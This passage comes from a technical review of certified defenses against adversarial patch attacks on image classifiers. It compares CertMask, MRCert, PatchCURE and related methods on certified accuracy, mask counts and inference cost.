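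The effect of the coverage number supports this explanation. These are the results for ViT on ImageNet with a 3% patch and 56-pixel masks:

| Coverage number (c) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.0% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 84.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 78.6% | 77.0% | 76.2% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 74.0% |

Certified accuracy mostly falls as c increases, which suggests that additional coverage does not strengthen the guarantee. This decline would be expected if each new mask adds another prediction that has to be correct.

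The voting rule can also explain why clean accuracy rises. With c = 1, a label that appears only once wins, so a single wrong prediction can cause a clean image to be misclassified. With c = 6, a wrong label has to appear exactly six times to win this way. The developers' formulas give more masks for a higher c, and their appendix mentions a longer running time, although their explanation for the accuracy gain suggests that a higher c means fewer masks.

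CertMask's 75.5% is also consistent with a detection result. Xiang and colleagues certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images for detection with Minority Reports, using PatchCleanser's 36 masks, and ViP's detection method reached 74.6%. CertMask's slightly higher figure is plausible because its masks are 48 pixels wide instead of 64. If 75.5% is a detection result, CertMask improves on Minority Reports by 1.2 points, and its 13.4-point lead over PatchCleanser compares two different guarantees.

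CertMask's clean accuracy of 84.5% would not apply under this guarantee. In Minority Reports, a false alarm on a clean image counts as an error, and Xiang and colleagues found that its certified accuracy was about 60% when its clean accuracy was about 84%. CertMask's two figures probably come from different procedures, one that always returns a label and one that requires all the labels to agree. If CertMask raised an alert at every disagreement, its clean accuracy would also be 75.5%.

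The results for large patches raise a separate doubt. *CertMask* reports about 62% certified accuracy with 120-pixel masks, but about 66.8% for patches up to 130 pixels wide, which require masks at least 130 pixels wide. This conflicts with the paper's finding that larger masks lower certified accuracy.

### A single round can need more passes

The main argument for CertMask is that its number of inference passes grows linearly with the number of masks, while double masking's worst case grows with the square. But CertMask needs many more masks. The paper does not report how many masks the experiments used or how long they took, so the numbers below are calculated from its formulas and the mask sizes it lists.

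| Patch | Patch side (pixels) | Mask side (pixels) | Masks for c = 1 | Masks for c = 3 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (CIFAR-10) | 14 | 16 | 12,544 | 75,264 |
| 1% | 22 | 32 | 529 | 3,060 |
| 2% | 32 | 48 | 196 | 1,176 |
| 3% | 39 | 56 | 196 | 1,080 |

For the 2% patch, one round takes 1,176 passes on every image, compared with 36 for PatchCleanser's first round and 666 for its certificate. At the ViT-B throughput given earlier, 1,176 passes would take about six seconds.

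The formulas somewhat overestimate the number of masks needed because they include patch centers at the edge of the image, where part of the patch would stick out. Counting only the 37,249 positions where the whole patch fits gives a minimum of 774 masks for c = 6, still more than 666.

The first row of the table cannot be right in practice. A 224 by 224 image has only 50,176 pixels, so 75,264 masks of the same size cannot all have different whole-pixel positions. The CIFAR-10 experiment must therefore have used repeated masks or a different arrangement.

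Part of the difference from PatchCleanser comes from CertMask's smaller masks. PatchCleanser's formula gives 144 masks at a width of 48 pixels. With these masks, challenger masking would need at most 287 passes per image and would guarantee recovery for every image with two-mask correctness. Its number of passes also grows linearly with the number of masks. CertMask's certification takes 1,176 passes at this mask size instead of 10,440, but it seems to do so by skipping the mask pairs that recovery depends on.

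*CertMask* was published in the AAAI proceedings on 14 March 2026, and its entry there lists no code, correction or reply. Two related papers from late 2026, MRCert and the traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues, do not cite CertMask and still rely on combinations of masks. The traffic-sign study uses double masking unchanged.

### MRCert certifies images during use

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE cannot show a user whether the guarantee holds for a particular image. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a 2023 paper about attacks that make small changes across a whole image, uses the term "inference-time certification" for issuing a certificate with each prediction. It notes that these certificates usually have to be computed fast enough for real-time use.

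MRCert issues certificates of this kind for patch attacks. A certificate means that changing any one patch-sized region of the input would not change the returned label. If the input already contains a patch, restoring the original pixels is one such change, so the label must be the same one the defense would return for the unpatched image.

Zhou and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the classifier is right on the clean image and that the input contains at most one patch. If the classifier consistently mistakes a clean cat for a dog, MRCert can certify the wrong label, "dog".

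MRCert chooses a label in four steps:

1. If the prediction under every pair of masks matches the prediction for the unmasked input, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for two different masks whose joint label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If there is such a pair, return its label.
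4. If none of these tests succeeds, return the label for the unmasked input.

The certificate applies a stricter test. For a label from step 1, every combination of three masks must give the same label. For a label from step 2, adding any three more masks must not change the chosen mask's label. MRCert issues no certificate for labels from steps 3 and 4.

The proof for step 1 is similar to the one for double masking. Suppose every combination of three masks on an input gives the label y, and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask m\* hides the patch, and the label under m\* remains y after adding any two more masks, so m\* passes the test in step 2. A mask that gives a different label fails the test because adding m\* changes the label back to y. If the attacked image passes step 1, all the masks give the same label as m\*, which is y.

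The certificate for step 2 needs four masks because the input may already have a patch when the attacker adds another.

Zhou and colleagues call a clean image "round-trip certified" if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination of up to four masks. MRCert then returns the true label and a certificate for every version of the image with one patch.

### What the certificates cost in accuracy

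On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE and VOT-CrossCert, a defense that votes on strips of the image. MRCert and PatchCURE used the same trained network, with 14x1 groups and a split at k = 6.

| Defense | Patch side (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | Not possible |
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
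| VOT-CrossCert | 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| VOT-CrossCert | 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

MRCert's clean accuracy is almost the same as PatchCURE's because images that pass step 1 keep their original label. Its certified accuracy is lower because three or four column masks hide much more of the image than two. VOT-CrossCert certifies slightly more clean images against the larger patch, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower.

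Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of the patched images. Counting labels without a certificate as well, it was correct on 49.0%, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE, which could not certify any of the images. MRCert was less accurate probably because its stricter test in step 2 rejects some correct labels that double masking would accept.

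With 16-pixel patches, the attack fooled the undefended network on about 85% of the images. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of these.

### When mask combinations become an inference cost

Double masking needs predictions for every pair of masks only to certify an image. Saxena and colleagues compute all 666 predictions once per image and reuse them for inference, which is efficient in an experiment but unnecessary in a deployed system.

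MRCert has to test the mask pairs at inference even when no certificate is computed, because an input passes step 1 only if the prediction under every pair matches the unmasked prediction. Computing the certificate also requires testing combinations of three or four masks.

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues use 12 masks for a 32-pixel patch and a network that shares half of its layers between the masks. The next table gives the resulting amount of computation, calculated from the number of combinations, and the counts for a set of 36 masks.

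| What the defense computes | Masks applied at once | Combinations of 12 masks | Equivalent full passes | Combinations of 36 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, first round | 1 | 12 | 6.5 | 36 |
| MRCert, label from step 1 | up to 2 | 78 | 40 | 666 |
| MRCert, certificate for step 1 | up to 3 | 298 | 150 | 7,806 |
| MRCert, certificate for step 2 | up to 4 | up to 793 | about 400 | up to 66,711 |

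A clean image that keeps its label under every pair therefore takes about six times as much computation as with PatchCURE, and about 23 times as much if the user also wants a certificate. These are upper estimates because some combinations of column masks hide the same columns. For example, adding a mask over columns 2 to 4 changes nothing if other masks already cover columns 1 to 3 and 3 to 5.

Zhou and colleagues' certification time of about 2.4 seconds per image therefore roughly indicates how long a user would wait for a certificate. A camera recording 30 frames per second would produce more than 70 frames in that time.

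Sharing more layers could let these certificates use much less computation. If all 12 layers ran before masking, as in the fastest PatchCURE models, evaluating all 793 combinations would add only about 4% to a single forward pass. Zhou and colleagues tested only the split at k = 6 and left faster versions to future work, so the accuracy of such a system is unknown.
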